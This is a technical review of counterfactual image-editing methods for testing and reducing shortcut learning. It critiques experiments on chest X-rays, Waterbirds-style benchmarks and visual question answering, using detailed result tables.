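The RadCF experiments use ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 X-rays each, drawn from the NIH data. The sets were deliberately built so that effusion is more common in PA images than in AP images, the opposite of what one would expect in a hospital. In the most biased set, 664 of the 695 X-rays with effusion are PA, and 5,053 of the 5,209 without it are AP. Predicting effusion for every PA image and no effusion for every AP image would be right 96.8% of the time. The least biased set still has a weak link, with effusion in 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images.

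They trained a convolutional network on each set and used RadCF to flip the view of every test image. The share of images for which the network's answer changed rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. The rise was nearly steady, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and change rate. As a control, they mirrored, shifted and recoloured the same X-rays without changing the view. The change rate stayed flat, which suggests that the rise came from flipping the view and not from a general sensitivity to altered images.

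The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because an answer counts as changed only if the predicted probability crosses 50%. In the least biased set, only 13% of the X-rays show effusion, so most predictions were probably well below 50% for either view. A flip that moved a prediction from 10% to 30% would not count. Some of the increase may therefore come from predictions lying closer to the threshold. Measuring the average change in probability would have avoided this problem.

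Over the same ten levels, AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. RadCF's developers conclude that the edited images reveal a shortcut that standard accuracy measures miss when the test data share the bias. But their test data can't have shared the strongest bias. On images like those in the most biased training set, predicting from the view alone would give an AUC of 0.96, and networks detect the view almost perfectly. The much lower AUCs they measured imply that the link between view and label was weaker in the test images. If so, the fall in AUC as the bias increased was already a sign of a problem.

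### Training on flipped views

To reduce reliance on the shortcut, the developers added view-flipped X-rays to the training set under their original effusion labels. This doubled the set, which is enough for one flipped copy of each image. If the edits are perfect, each view in the most biased set then contains 695 X-rays with effusion and 5,209 without. In the linear model, the same balance brought the shortcut's weight to zero.

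They compared this with two other treatments that also doubled the set. Upsampling repeats X-rays from the rare combinations of view and effusion, and ordinary augmentation crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases images. The table gives average results over five training runs, each with different patients held out.

| Treatment | Change rate, weakest bias | Change rate, middle level | Change rate, strongest bias | AUC on real X-rays, strongest bias |
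|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Upsampling | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| Flipped views | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

The untreated change rate under the strongest bias is 59.3% here but 47% in the ten-level experiment. The two figures are compatible because the second varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. The result for flipped views was much more stable, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

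In the most biased set, upsampling had only 31 AP images with effusion to repeat, few enough for a network to memorise. Upsampling's higher change rate under the weakest bias may be another effect of the 50% threshold, because repeating rare cases of effusion makes the disease look more common and pushes more predictions towards 50%.

### The result on real X-rays

If the same generator made the training and test images, a classifier could do well on this reliance test by learning the generator's quirks. To avoid this, the developers used two versions of RadCF. For the training copies, they adapted only the network that changes the compressed image. For the test, they also adapted the autoencoder. This is better than using one generator for both, but the two versions share a design and may leave similar traces in their images.

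Tests on real X-rays did not confirm the improvement. Under the strongest bias, AUC was 0.712 with flipped views and 0.703 without any mitigation, a difference well within the variation between runs. Upsampling had the highest average, at 0.734. Under the weakest bias, the network trained with flipped views reached 0.852, although its training set contained slightly fewer real cases of effusion. If the network had stopped using the view and learned to recognise fluid, its AUC under the strongest bias should have been closer to 0.852, though the shortage of AP images with effusion would have lowered it somewhat.

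The classifier may have switched to other signs of the original view. Pacemakers, tubes and other devices are more common in some views than in others, and a careful view edit leaves them in place. They would still predict the label in both the originals and the copies, so the classifier could rely on them without changing its answer when the view flips. The inferred noise may also carry information about the original view. RadCF's developers tested this for the version that adapts only the second network, the kind they used for the training copies. A linear classifier recovered the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance. They did not test whether this information remains visible in the finished X-ray.

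The generator also had an advantage over the classifier because it had learned from the much larger NIH training set, where effusion is too rare to be as strongly linked to the view as it is in the most biased subset. A hospital whose entire collection has the bias would have to train its generator on biased images too.

A more convincing check would use real X-rays with the correlation reversed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) did this for effusion, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The harm from the shortcut became clear when the test data reversed the correlation rather than removing it. The study compared other methods, and the most consistent one combined rebalanced data with a penalty that separates disease from shortcut inside the network.

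### Does the edit preserve the fluid?

The reliance test assumes that flipping the view leaves the effusion unchanged. The RadCF paper checks this by training separate classifiers to read the edited images. These recognised the new view in 99.6% of the edits but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Either the edits sometimes add or remove fluid, or the classifier often misreads it.

The classifier probably causes much of the error. It consists of two networks, one for each view, which reached AUCs of only 0.863 for PA and 0.812 for AP on real X-rays. The developers also tried six publicly available effusion classifiers, which correctly identified 68% to 88% of real X-rays with effusion and 69% to 78% of those without. At such error rates, a classifier would mislabel many perfect edits. Three other kinds of generator scored similarly on view edits, between 70.6% and 76.2%.

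Edits of sex and age suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The effusion classifier found the original status in 80.7% of cases after sex edits and 82.7% after age edits, which is 8 to 10 points higher than after view edits. The difference may arise because changing the view also changes which of the two networks processes the image. It may also come from the edit itself, because fluid looks different in a patient who is lying down, and the generator has to redraw it. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) gives an example of an edit changing more than its target. Changing the disease finding in chest X-rays with a common method of steering generators also shifted the patients' apparent race and sex.

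Radiologists could check whether the edits also change the fluid by reading originals and edits without knowing which is which. Until then, some answers may change because the fluid changed, so the lowest change rate this test can reach is unknown. Even with almost no bias, the networks trained without augmentation changed 7% to 11% of their answers. The 11.5% after augmentation is therefore about as low as can be expected, and does not by itself indicate that the network still relies on the view.

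### Removing pacemakers and drains

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) edited medical devices, which are smaller targets than the view. It used FastDiME, one of the generators that Bender and colleagues later tried in their correction method. FastDiME uses a diffusion model, and at each step of the noise removal a classifier trained to detect pacemakers, for instance, steers the image towards "no pacemaker". The older DiME generated a complete clean image at every step to work out the direction. FastDiME uses a quick estimate instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes. It also restricts changes to the regions where the estimate differs most from the original, so that the rest of the chest stays the same.

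The network that steers the edit is separate from the disease classifier under test, so the edits are used to test how the classifier responds when a suspected shortcut changes, not to explain the classifier. Weng and colleagues trained disease classifiers on sets in which the shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of diseased patients and in 0%, 25% or 50% of healthy ones, respectively. At 50%, shortcut and disease are unrelated. The classifiers detected an enlarged heart, with pacemakers as the shortcut, or a collapsed lung, with chest drains as the shortcut. A third dataset contained photographs of skin lesions, some with ruler markings.

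| Disease and shortcut | Average change in probability at 100%, 75%, 50% | AUC on balanced real images at 100%, 75%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.58, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.65, 0.73, 0.71 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 0.19, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.70, 0.82, 0.85 |

The average change in probability, which doesn't depend on a 50% threshold, rises with the correlation in all three cases. Results on real images are consistent with this. The classifiers trained at 100% correlation reached an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same perfect correlation but did much worse on balanced ones. Weng and colleagues note that accuracy alone could not have identified the shortcut. If pacemakers tend to appear together with text markers on the X-ray, either could be the shortcut, and only editing the images can separate their effects.

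The pacemaker result also shows how much of the change is noise. With no correlation between pacemakers and disease, the predicted probability of disease still changed by an average of 0.12 in absolute terms. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled, so the average signed change was only +0.01 after removing a pacemaker and +0.02 after adding one. At 100% correlation, removing a pacemaker lowered the probability by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. Signed changes are therefore a better guide to the model's reliance on the shortcut than absolute changes.

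A weak edit can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. At 100%, adding a chest drain raised the probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The classifier clearly used drains, so the removals were probably incomplete. The drain detector's confidence changed by only 0.22 on average after removal, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. Many of the drain labels were also uncertain because another network had predicted some of them, according to the appendix of *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

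Weng and colleagues suggest adding such edits to the training data to reduce shortcut learning, but they did not try it. They also warn that the generator may change signs of disease along with the device. To limit this, they trained the device detector only on X-rays of diseased patients.

### A black dot as the shortcut

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) reverse Weng and colleagues' approach by changing the diagnosis and observing the shortcut. They placed a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of 10% of the healthy X-rays and most of those showing pneumonia (90% according to their text, but 78% by the image counts in their table). A second dataset had a real shortcut, medical devices, which appeared in 91% of the X-rays showing effusion and 9% of the healthy ones.

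For each image, a generator produces a counterfactual explanation of the disease classifier. A separate network $d$ estimates the probability that an image contains the dot. The Spurious Correlation Latching Score is

$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x_{\text{cf}})|,$$

where $x$ is the original and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the counterfactual. If the generator turns "sick" into "healthy" by erasing the dot, the score is close to 1. If it clears the lungs and leaves the dot alone, the score is close to 0.

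An ordinarily trained classifier scored 0.80 with the dot and 0.76 with the devices. Classifiers trained with Group DRO, the reweighting method of Sagawa and colleagues, scored 0.12 and 0.22. None of the classifiers were trained on edited images, so the result is about robust optimisation, not counterfactual data augmentation. It still helps show how explanations behave when a classifier stops relying on a shortcut.

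Kumar and colleagues describe a high score as poor performance. That is a fair judgement of the classifier but not of its explanations, as with feedback accuracy. The drop from 0.80 to 0.12 is therefore not evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

The score measures the classifier's reliance on the dot only if the explanations are faithful, and they may not be. The generator is trained to make edited images resemble real X-rays of the other class. Few healthy X-rays have a dot, so this training encourages the generator to erase the dot whether or not the classifier uses it. But the same was true for both classifiers, so it can't easily explain the large difference between them. The Group DRO classifiers were also more accurate on the rare combinations, such as sick patients without a dot, which supports the conclusion that they relied on the shortcut less. Erasing only the dot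 and measuring the change in the diagnosis would have tested this directly.

### Edited training images and accuracy on real X-rays

Two other studies of edited X-rays report gains on real X-rays. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) edits X-rays according to written descriptions, for example removing an effusion while leaving a pacemaker in place. Adding the edited images to the training set raised accuracy for effusion from 80% to 88%. However, the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, in which effusion and medical devices tend to occur together, so the gain does not establish that the classifier relies less on devices.

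In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied the presence of a second disease as a shortcut, and tested their classifier on X-rays from other hospitals. Many networks predict several diseases at once. Because sick patients often have several findings, a lung mass, for example, may raise the predicted probability of a hernia. Their generator adds one disease to an existing X-ray. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and for the six diseases kept in the study, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases.

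When the generator added one disease to a normal X-ray, four existing networks also gave higher scores to other diseases. Some of these increases were correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart as well, in 35% to 50% of cases for most of the diseases. Cooke and colleagues accounted for this in the labels they used to train their own network. For example, if readers had found an enlarged heart in 40% of the images with an added mass, the label for "enlarged heart" on such images was 0.4.

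A network trained on 65,315 real and 136,000 synthetic X-rays had a 1 to 11% higher AUC for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals than an existing network trained only on real X-rays. The RadCF experiment lacks this kind of evidence. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the new network was also trained on far more images and was not compared with a network trained on as many synthetic X-rays without the paired edits.

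In the reliance test after training, adding one disease no longer raised most of the other predictions, but the network now tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present. The linear model can also overcorrect in this way. Cooke and colleagues attribute the network's overcorrection to the edits, which added only one disease at a time. They suggest adding several diseases to the same X-ray or recalibrating the network during training.

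## Experiments that edit the regions an attribution map marks

In the chest X-ray experiments, researchers named a shortcut and then edited it. When nobody knows the shortcut, researchers can use an attribution map of the trained classifier to choose which regions to edit. The map has to be faithful before retraining, because its errors end up in the training data. If a classifier relies on the lake but its map marks the duck, the edits will remove ducks and leave lakes labeled "waterbird", which strengthens the shortcut.

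### Searching for the regions that decide the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, introduced Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA). They argue that networks often learn only one of several cues that would each be sufficient. People can recognise a swan from any of several body parts, but a network may depend on a single part, or on the lake. SS-CA removes that cue from a copy of the image and keeps the label:

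1. Divide the image into regions that do not overlap.
2. Choose a rival class, which is the wrong class with the highest score.
3. Build up a set of regions $S$ one at a time, always adding the region that gives the highest value of $F(S)$, defined below. Stop when hiding the set makes the network confident enough in the rival, or when the set reaches a fixed size.
4. Replace the regions in $S$ with a filling.
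5. Train on originals and edited copies together, under the original labels, and repeat the search with the updated network.

The search adapts LIMA, an earlier attribution method that ranks regions instead of single pixels. Its score is

$$F(S) = \lambda_1\bigl[f_r(I \setminus S) + 1 - f_r(S)\bigr] + \lambda_2\bigl[1 - f_y(I \setminus S) + f_y(S)\bigr],$$

where $f_y$ and $f_r$ are the network's confidence in the correct class and the rival. $I \setminus S$ is the image with the regions hidden, and $f(S)$ refers to an image in which only those regions are visible. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two classes.

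Suppose a network's confidence in "waterbird" is 0.30 with the lake hidden and 0.85 with only the lake visible. Its confidence is 0.80 with the bird hidden and 0.60 with only the bird visible. With "landbird" as the only rival and both weights at 1/2, the lake scores 0.70 + 0.85 = 1.55 and the bird scores 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. The search therefore selects the lake, and the copy shows the bird without it, still labelled "waterbird". Chang and colleagues needed human outlines to make this label-preserving edit.

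### From background patches to blur

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, fills the regions with background patches from other ImageNet pictures. Chen and colleagues reasoned that blacked-out areas or noise would look artificial and could become a new shortcut. They kept only copies in which the rival's confidence passed a threshold.

The 2026 revision instead blurs the regions, keeps only their coarse (low-frequency) content, or replaces them with an average colour. This is meant to weaken the local evidence "without destroying the original image semantics". A pasted patch also weakens that evidence, but it adds edges and content from another photograph.

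The revision also has a filter that keeps a copy only if the classifier still labels it correctly. This guards against copies in which the swan is no longer recognisable. However, if a network depends entirely on the lake, weakening the lake will change its prediction, and the filter will discard a copy that could have corrected that dependence.

The table gives accuracy for classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

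| Training set | Test set | Ordinary training | First version | Revision, map guidance without the new fill | Revision, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 89.50% | 91.14% | 91.14% | 92.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-R | 60.94% | 62.59% | 62.59% | 67.97% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-Sketch | 57.56% | 59.07% | 59.07% | 61.86% |
| Full ImageNet | ImageNet | 71.44% | 72.07% | 72.35% | 77.14% |
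| Full ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 31.63% | 31.89% | 34.77% | 49.67% |
| Full ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 33.94% | 34.35% | 35.86% | 38.02% |

Most of the revision's larger gains come from the new fill. For models trained on the full ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 18.0 points, 14.9 of them only after the new fill was added. In the first version, adding background patches to the search had raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 by just 0.14 points. The experiments compare maps with each other but never apply the blur to randomly chosen regions, so they do not rule out that blurring any part of the training images would have helped.

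The baseline is also weak. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), the same CLIP network scored 42.3% on the same drawings without any training on ImageNet and 39.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both figures are higher than the revision's best result of 38.02%. In the first version, Chen and colleagues used a very low learning rate of one millionth and, for CLIP, trained only a final layer. Their ordinary classifier may not have finished learning the task, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to shortcuts.

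None of these test sets isolates a shortcut either. A classifier that does better on cartoons may rely less on backgrounds, or it may have learned more about shape. Worst-group accuracy on a dataset with a known shortcut would have been more informative, but the test sets in both versions lack group labels.

### How much the map contributes

The first version compared several maps as guides on ImageNet-100. Ordinary training reached 89.50% accuracy. Grad-CAM raised this to 90.04%, LIMA to 90.41%, and the counterfactual version of LIMA described above to 91.14%. A counterfactual version of Grad-CAM lowered it to 89.14%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a poor map can mislead the network during training.

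That is plausible, but they did not measure how faithful the competing maps were. The maps may also differ in the size and shape of the regions they select, which could itself affect accuracy. In the revision, counterfactual Grad-CAM reached 71.80% on the full ImageNet, slightly better than ordinary training.

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples* includes the missing control, which is to choose the edited regions at random. Its method replaces patches of a training image with patches from another image and trains the network to match the original pretrained CLIP's representation of the result, so the edited image needs no label. Average accuracy on five datasets that differ from ImageNet in style, viewpoint or difficulty was 53.1% when an attribution map chose the patches most relevant to the label, 52.7% when the patches were chosen at random, and 52.6% when the least relevant patches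 were chosen. The map therefore added very little. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 44.2%, and imitating the pretrained network without replacing any patches raised this to 51.3%, so most of the improvement came from the imitation.

One reason may be that the masks were inaccurate. At one tested threshold, they covered 25% of the image but only 48% of the object. The intersection over union between mask and object ranged from 0.15 to 0.48 across thresholds. This metric measures plausibility, but it is relevant here because the method is meant to remove the object.

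Neither version of SS-CA measures the faithfulness of the retrained network's maps, or compares it with the faithfulness of the maps before retraining. Both include examples with curves that show how the network's confidence changes as the selected regions are removed. The search chose those regions because removing them changes the confidence, so the curves confirm only that the search worked on those images.

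### When the marked region is the bird

No step in SS-CA checks whether a marked region is a core feature or a shortcut. The search would select a swan's neck as readily as a lake, although the first version calls the regions spurious. Hiding the neck does no harm if the rest of the swan is visible, and it may teach the network to use the wings and body as well. If the search selects the whole swan, however, the edited copy shows only the lake but is still labelled "swan".

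Suppose we add to the linear model's training set a copy of each image with the more heavily weighted feature set to zero and the label unchanged. With the earlier numbers, that feature is the background. Its weight falls from 0.67 to 0.50, the bird's weight rises from 0.17 to 0.375, and accuracy on opposite backgrounds rises from 9.0% to 39.1%.

Exchanging the two variances makes the bird the cleaner signal and gives it the larger weight from the start, so the same procedure erases the bird. The bird's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.50, the background's rises from 0.17 to 0.375, and accuracy on opposite backgrounds drops from 91.0% to 60.9%. The model is linear, so the explanation is exact in both cases. Even with a faithful map, someone still has to know which features are core.

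*Where Not to Learn* (2026) supplies this knowledge with a box or mask drawn by a person. It also uses LIMA to find the regions behind a prediction, but it penalises the network only for regions outside the box or mask. Training therefore does not penalise the network for correctly relying on the object, but the method requires the human annotation that SS-CA was designed to avoid.

### Hiding the first cues a network finds

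*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler procedure. It trained a network normally, then computed an attribution map for every training image with a variant of Grad-CAM. It blacked out all pixels whose score was more than two standard deviations above the image's mean and trained the network for one more pass through the masked images. With more passes or a high learning rate, the network forgot useful features it had already learned.

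Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues write that MaskTune's masks hide the first cues a network learns, spurious or not, so that it learns to use others too. This works only if enough of the object remains visible. Later papers describe MaskTune less carefully, as assuming that highly attributed regions are shortcuts.

One MaskTune experiment compares masking guided by the attribution map with random masking. It used handwritten digits in two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with a small blue square on 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. When the test images had the square on the second group instead, MaskTune did much better than both ordinary training and random masking. The map was evidently useful here, where the shortcut was a single compact spot.

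The effect was smaller on photographs. On ImageNet-9, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.1% with backgrounds from the same class and from 75.6% to 78.6% with random ones, so the background gap only narrowed from 14.2 to 12.5 points. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. The starting accuracy was high because the researchers had corrected wrong labels and removed pictures containing several birds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also note that masks cannot remove a shortcut that consists of a faint colour change across the whole image, which some cameras and medical devices produce.

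### Choosing which side of the mask to keep

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) first checked which regions the maps mark after ordinary training in *Decompose-and-Compose*. On Waterbirds, the average score was higher for the bird than for the background. The Dominoes dataset pairs each photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1, and the digit is a shortcut because it matches the vehicle in 90% of training images. On this dataset, the average score was higher for the digit than for the vehicle. They conclude that a network relies more on whichever part makes the label easier to predict.

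Their method splits each image into a predictive part and a remainder. It hides the pixels with the lowest scores in steps of 20% and finds the point where the network's loss begins to rise steeply. The pixels still visible at that point are the predictive part. The method then pastes the predictive part of one image onto the remainder of an image from another class, fills any gaps with an average colour, and retrains the network's last layer on the resulting images.

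The composite's correct label depends on which part is the core feature. If the map marks the bird, the composite takes the label of the image that supplied the marked part. If the map marks the shortcut, the method inverts the masks. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues try both the original and inverted masks and keep whichever gives better worst-group accuracy on validation images. This requires group labels for those images, so a person still has to know the shortcut.

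Choosing wrongly between the original and inverted masks greatly reduces worst-group accuracy. According to the supplement of *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), accuracy for the worst group on the Waterbirds validation set was 88.4% with the original masks and 22.6% with inverted ones. On Dominoes the order was reversed, with 19.6% for the original masks and 89.2% for the inverted ones. The inverted Waterbirds masks in effect label each picture by its background, so they train the network to use the shortcut.

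These large differences show that the maps separate the core feature from the shortcut quite well, but not that the maps are faithful, because a map that always outlined the bird would do equally well on Waterbirds.

The choice applies to a whole dataset, although a network may rely on the bird in one photograph and the lake in another. To limit this problem, the method uses only images with a low loss, where the map is more likely to mark the expected part. The method works less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. Original and inverted masks gave almost the same worst-group accuracy there, 84.6% and 83.9%, apparently because the maps covered only part of the hair. Hair length and volume also correlate with hair colour in this dataset, and cutting out the hair cannot separate these features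 from its colour.

### Using the map only as a filter

Diffusion Driven Balancing (*DDB*; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) chooses the region to edit with a segmentation model rather than an attribution map. The model finds the object from a word such as "bird", and the image generator Stable Diffusion paints an animal of the other class in its place. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest, with a new label. To help the generator draw the right kind of bird, the researchers tune a new "word" for each class on 20 to 40 pictures. Without this step, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.0% to 88.9%.

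The ordinarily trained classifier then filters the edited pictures. A picture passes only if the classifier's confidence in the old class falls below a set level and the repainted region's attribution for the new class is high enough. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compute the attribution with Integrated Gradients, using the original photograph as the baseline.

When the baseline is the original image, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that has not changed, and the scores add up to the change in the classifier's output. If the generator changes only the masked region, the total for that region equals the rise in the score for the new class. Subtracting one output from the other would give the same number, so the map is almost unnecessary, and the usual doubts about whether a map is faithful don't apply to the filter.

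The filter still depends on a biased classifier. If a network used only the background, its output would hardly change when a convincing waterbird replaced a landbird, and the filter would reject the picture. The networks in these experiments must have responded to the animals to some extent, because filtering helped. It raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA. On MetaShift, where cats tend to appear with beds and sofas, and dogs with benches and bikes, the filter rejected 299 of 400 dogs repainted as cats. Many of the original dogs were tiny or missing from the picture.

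The table compares worst-group accuracy. It includes DFR, the last-layer retraining method that Delzer and Bender also tested.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 41.7% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 65.8% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% | not reported |
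| DFR | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |

The third augmentation method comes from a separate paper, in which ordinary training scored 74.6% on Waterbirds, 42.2% on CelebA and 67.0% on MetaShift. MaskTune's Waterbirds score matches its score on the corrected dataset, where ordinary training reached 80.8%, so the table overstates MaskTune's improvement.

MaskTune scored 7 points below ordinary training on Dominoes, even though the maps mostly marked the digit, which is the shortcut. It helped on Waterbirds, even though the maps mostly marked the bird, which is the core feature. Both results contradict the simple prediction that hiding shortcuts helps and hiding core features hurts. On Waterbirds, hiding part of a bird may have made the network learn other parts of it. The failure on Dominoes is harder to explain, though coarse masks could have left enough of the digit visible for the network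 to use, or covered some of the vehicle.

The two stronger methods had the advantage of choosing their settings with group labels on validation images, whereas MaskTune used no group labels. DFR trained directly on group-labelled validation images and, without using attribution maps or edited images, did about as well as Decompose-and-Compose on Waterbirds and Dominoes.

Another way to avoid depending on the classifier's map is to train a separate network to find the object. Roder and Schweighofer did this for their background-swapping method, using 287 Waterbirds images (about 6% of the training set) in which each patch was labelled as bird or background. This network's errors do not depend on which shortcut the classifier has learned.

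## Experiments in visual question answering, with control conditions

Only some of the experiments on attribution-guided editing compared the chosen regions with random ones. Researchers in visual question answering (VQA) have taken this control further. A VQA model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What colour is the man's tie?" Older models pick the answer from a list of 2,000 to 3,000 candidates.

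The best-known shortcut in VQA is to guess the answer from the question without using the image. If "2" is the most common answer to "how many" questions in the training set, a model can do well by always answering "2" to them. The VQA-CP datasets expose this shortcut because each type of question has different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. In version 2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. UpDn, a standard model that represents an image as a set of detected objects, scores 64.4% on ordinary VQA data and 40.1% on VQA-CP. However, because the balance of "yes" and "no" is reversed in the test set, any training that weakens a model's tendency to answer "no" will raise its score, even if the model uses the image no more than before.

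### Removing objects

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) removed objects from photographs to make both label-preserving and label-changing edits. They used existing outlines for 80 kinds of object and filled the gaps with a generative network. For label-preserving edits, they removed objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, using a list of synonyms to match words such as "biker" to the category "person". They did not remove large objects or any that noticeably overlapped an object in the question. For label-changing edits, they used counting questions, where removing one of three dogs, for example, changes the answer to "How many dogs are there?" from 3 to 2.

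Removing an irrelevant object changed the answer in 17.9% of cases for a simple network, 7.9% for one with an attention mechanism and 6.5% for one built from modules. Three people checked 4,960 edits that had changed at least one network's answer. For 91% of these, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct, so faulty edits explain only a small part of the changes.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the changes to spurious correlations. They note that the simple network changed a wrong answer to the right one in 6.9% of cases, which would almost never happen if edits shifted its answers at random among 3,000 candidates. That comparison is too lenient, because on a yes-or-no question almost any disturbance that changes a wrong answer will correct it. Painting over an empty patch of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the editing itself.

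Adding the label-preserving edits to the training data reduced the share of changed answers only slightly, from 17.2% to 16.1% for the simple network and by less than half a percentage point for the other two. Counting improved more. Before training on edits, the three networks failed to lower their count by one in 77% to 84% of cases. Training on both kinds of edit reduced this to between 52% and 60%, and accuracy on real images stayed almost the same.

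Label-changing edits alone reduced these failures by about 40% instead of 30%, but they also lowered accuracy. Part of that larger reduction may be spurious, since a network could learn to subtract one whenever it detects a painted-over patch. Label-preserving edits leave the same traces without changing the answer, so they make that shortcut less useful.

These tests measure reliance and provide little evidence about explanations. Agarwal and colleagues looked at attention maps for one network, but the maps were too diffuse to show why its answers changed.

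### Masking the objects behind an answer

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, used the model itself to decide what to hide, as SS-CA later did for image classifiers. Unlike SS-CA, their method (CSS) also changes the label:

1. Select the objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Score each object by how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in the object's features.
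3. Hide the highest-scoring objects, as few as are needed to reach a fixed share of the total.
4. Run the model on the hidden objects alone, and remove from the label any correct answer that is among its top predictions.

If the model can answer "green" from the tie alone, the image without the tie gets the label "not green". In practice, this usually means setting the target to zero for every candidate answer. CSS also edits questions the same way, masking the word "tie" and keeping the image. A 2021 extension, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, uses soft labels instead.

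On VQA-CP, CSS raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.2%. It helped more with LMH, a version of UpDn trained alongside a model that receives only the question, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 59.0%. LMH's gain was largest on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 69.8% to 84.4%. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, it rose only from 45.5% to 48.2%. On ordinary VQA data, CSS lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.6% to 59.9%. Chen and colleagues compared settings, such as the number of objects to hide, on the test set itself, which tends to inflate the best result.

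They also report better explanations. To score an explanation, they take the object with the largest gradient and measure how similar its name is to the nouns in the question and answer. The score for LMH rose from 29.7% to 33.4%. This score measures plausibility, and it is circular because the same word similarity helped select the objects to hide. Hiding objects alone raised the score to only 30.2%, so most of the increase came from adding the edited questions.

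In another test, which is closer to a reliance test, they deleted an important noun from each question and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. The average fall was 7.4 points before CSS and 9.0 points after it. But questions that the model had answered wrongly counted as zero, so part of the increase reflects higher accuracy.

### Using the difference between two images

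Ordinary augmentation treats the original and the edited copy as two unrelated examples. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, also use the difference between them. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the features of an image and its label-changing partner, and $g$ the gradient of the network's output at $x$. Their method adds this term to the loss:

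$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x' - x)}{\|g\|\,\|x' - x\|}.$$

The term is zero when the gradient points straight from the image to its partner, so that the output changes fastest along the edit. (This sign is right if the partner has the higher label. If the edit removes the object, the direction has to be reversed, which the printed formula omits.)

In the linear model, a perfect label-changing edit alters only the core feature. The gradient is the weight vector, so the extra term can be zero only if the shortcut has zero weight. A single pair is enough to provide this constraint, whereas ordinary augmentation needed a copy of every image to cancel the correlation.

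Teney and colleagues tested the method on a network that lists the kinds of object in a photograph. When objects often appear together, such as surfboards and people, the network can use one as a shortcut for predicting the other. The edited images came from Agarwal and colleagues' object-removal network. As a control, Teney and colleagues applied gradient supervision to random pairs of images. The table gives mean average precision, a score that is high if the network ranks the objects in the picture above absent ones.

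| Training | Original photographs | Edited images | Edited images with new combinations of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| With edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With gradient supervision, true pairs | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With gradient supervision, random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement on edited images came from ordinary augmentation. Gradient supervision added 1.2 points with true pairs and nothing with random ones, so its benefit depended on the information in the pairs.

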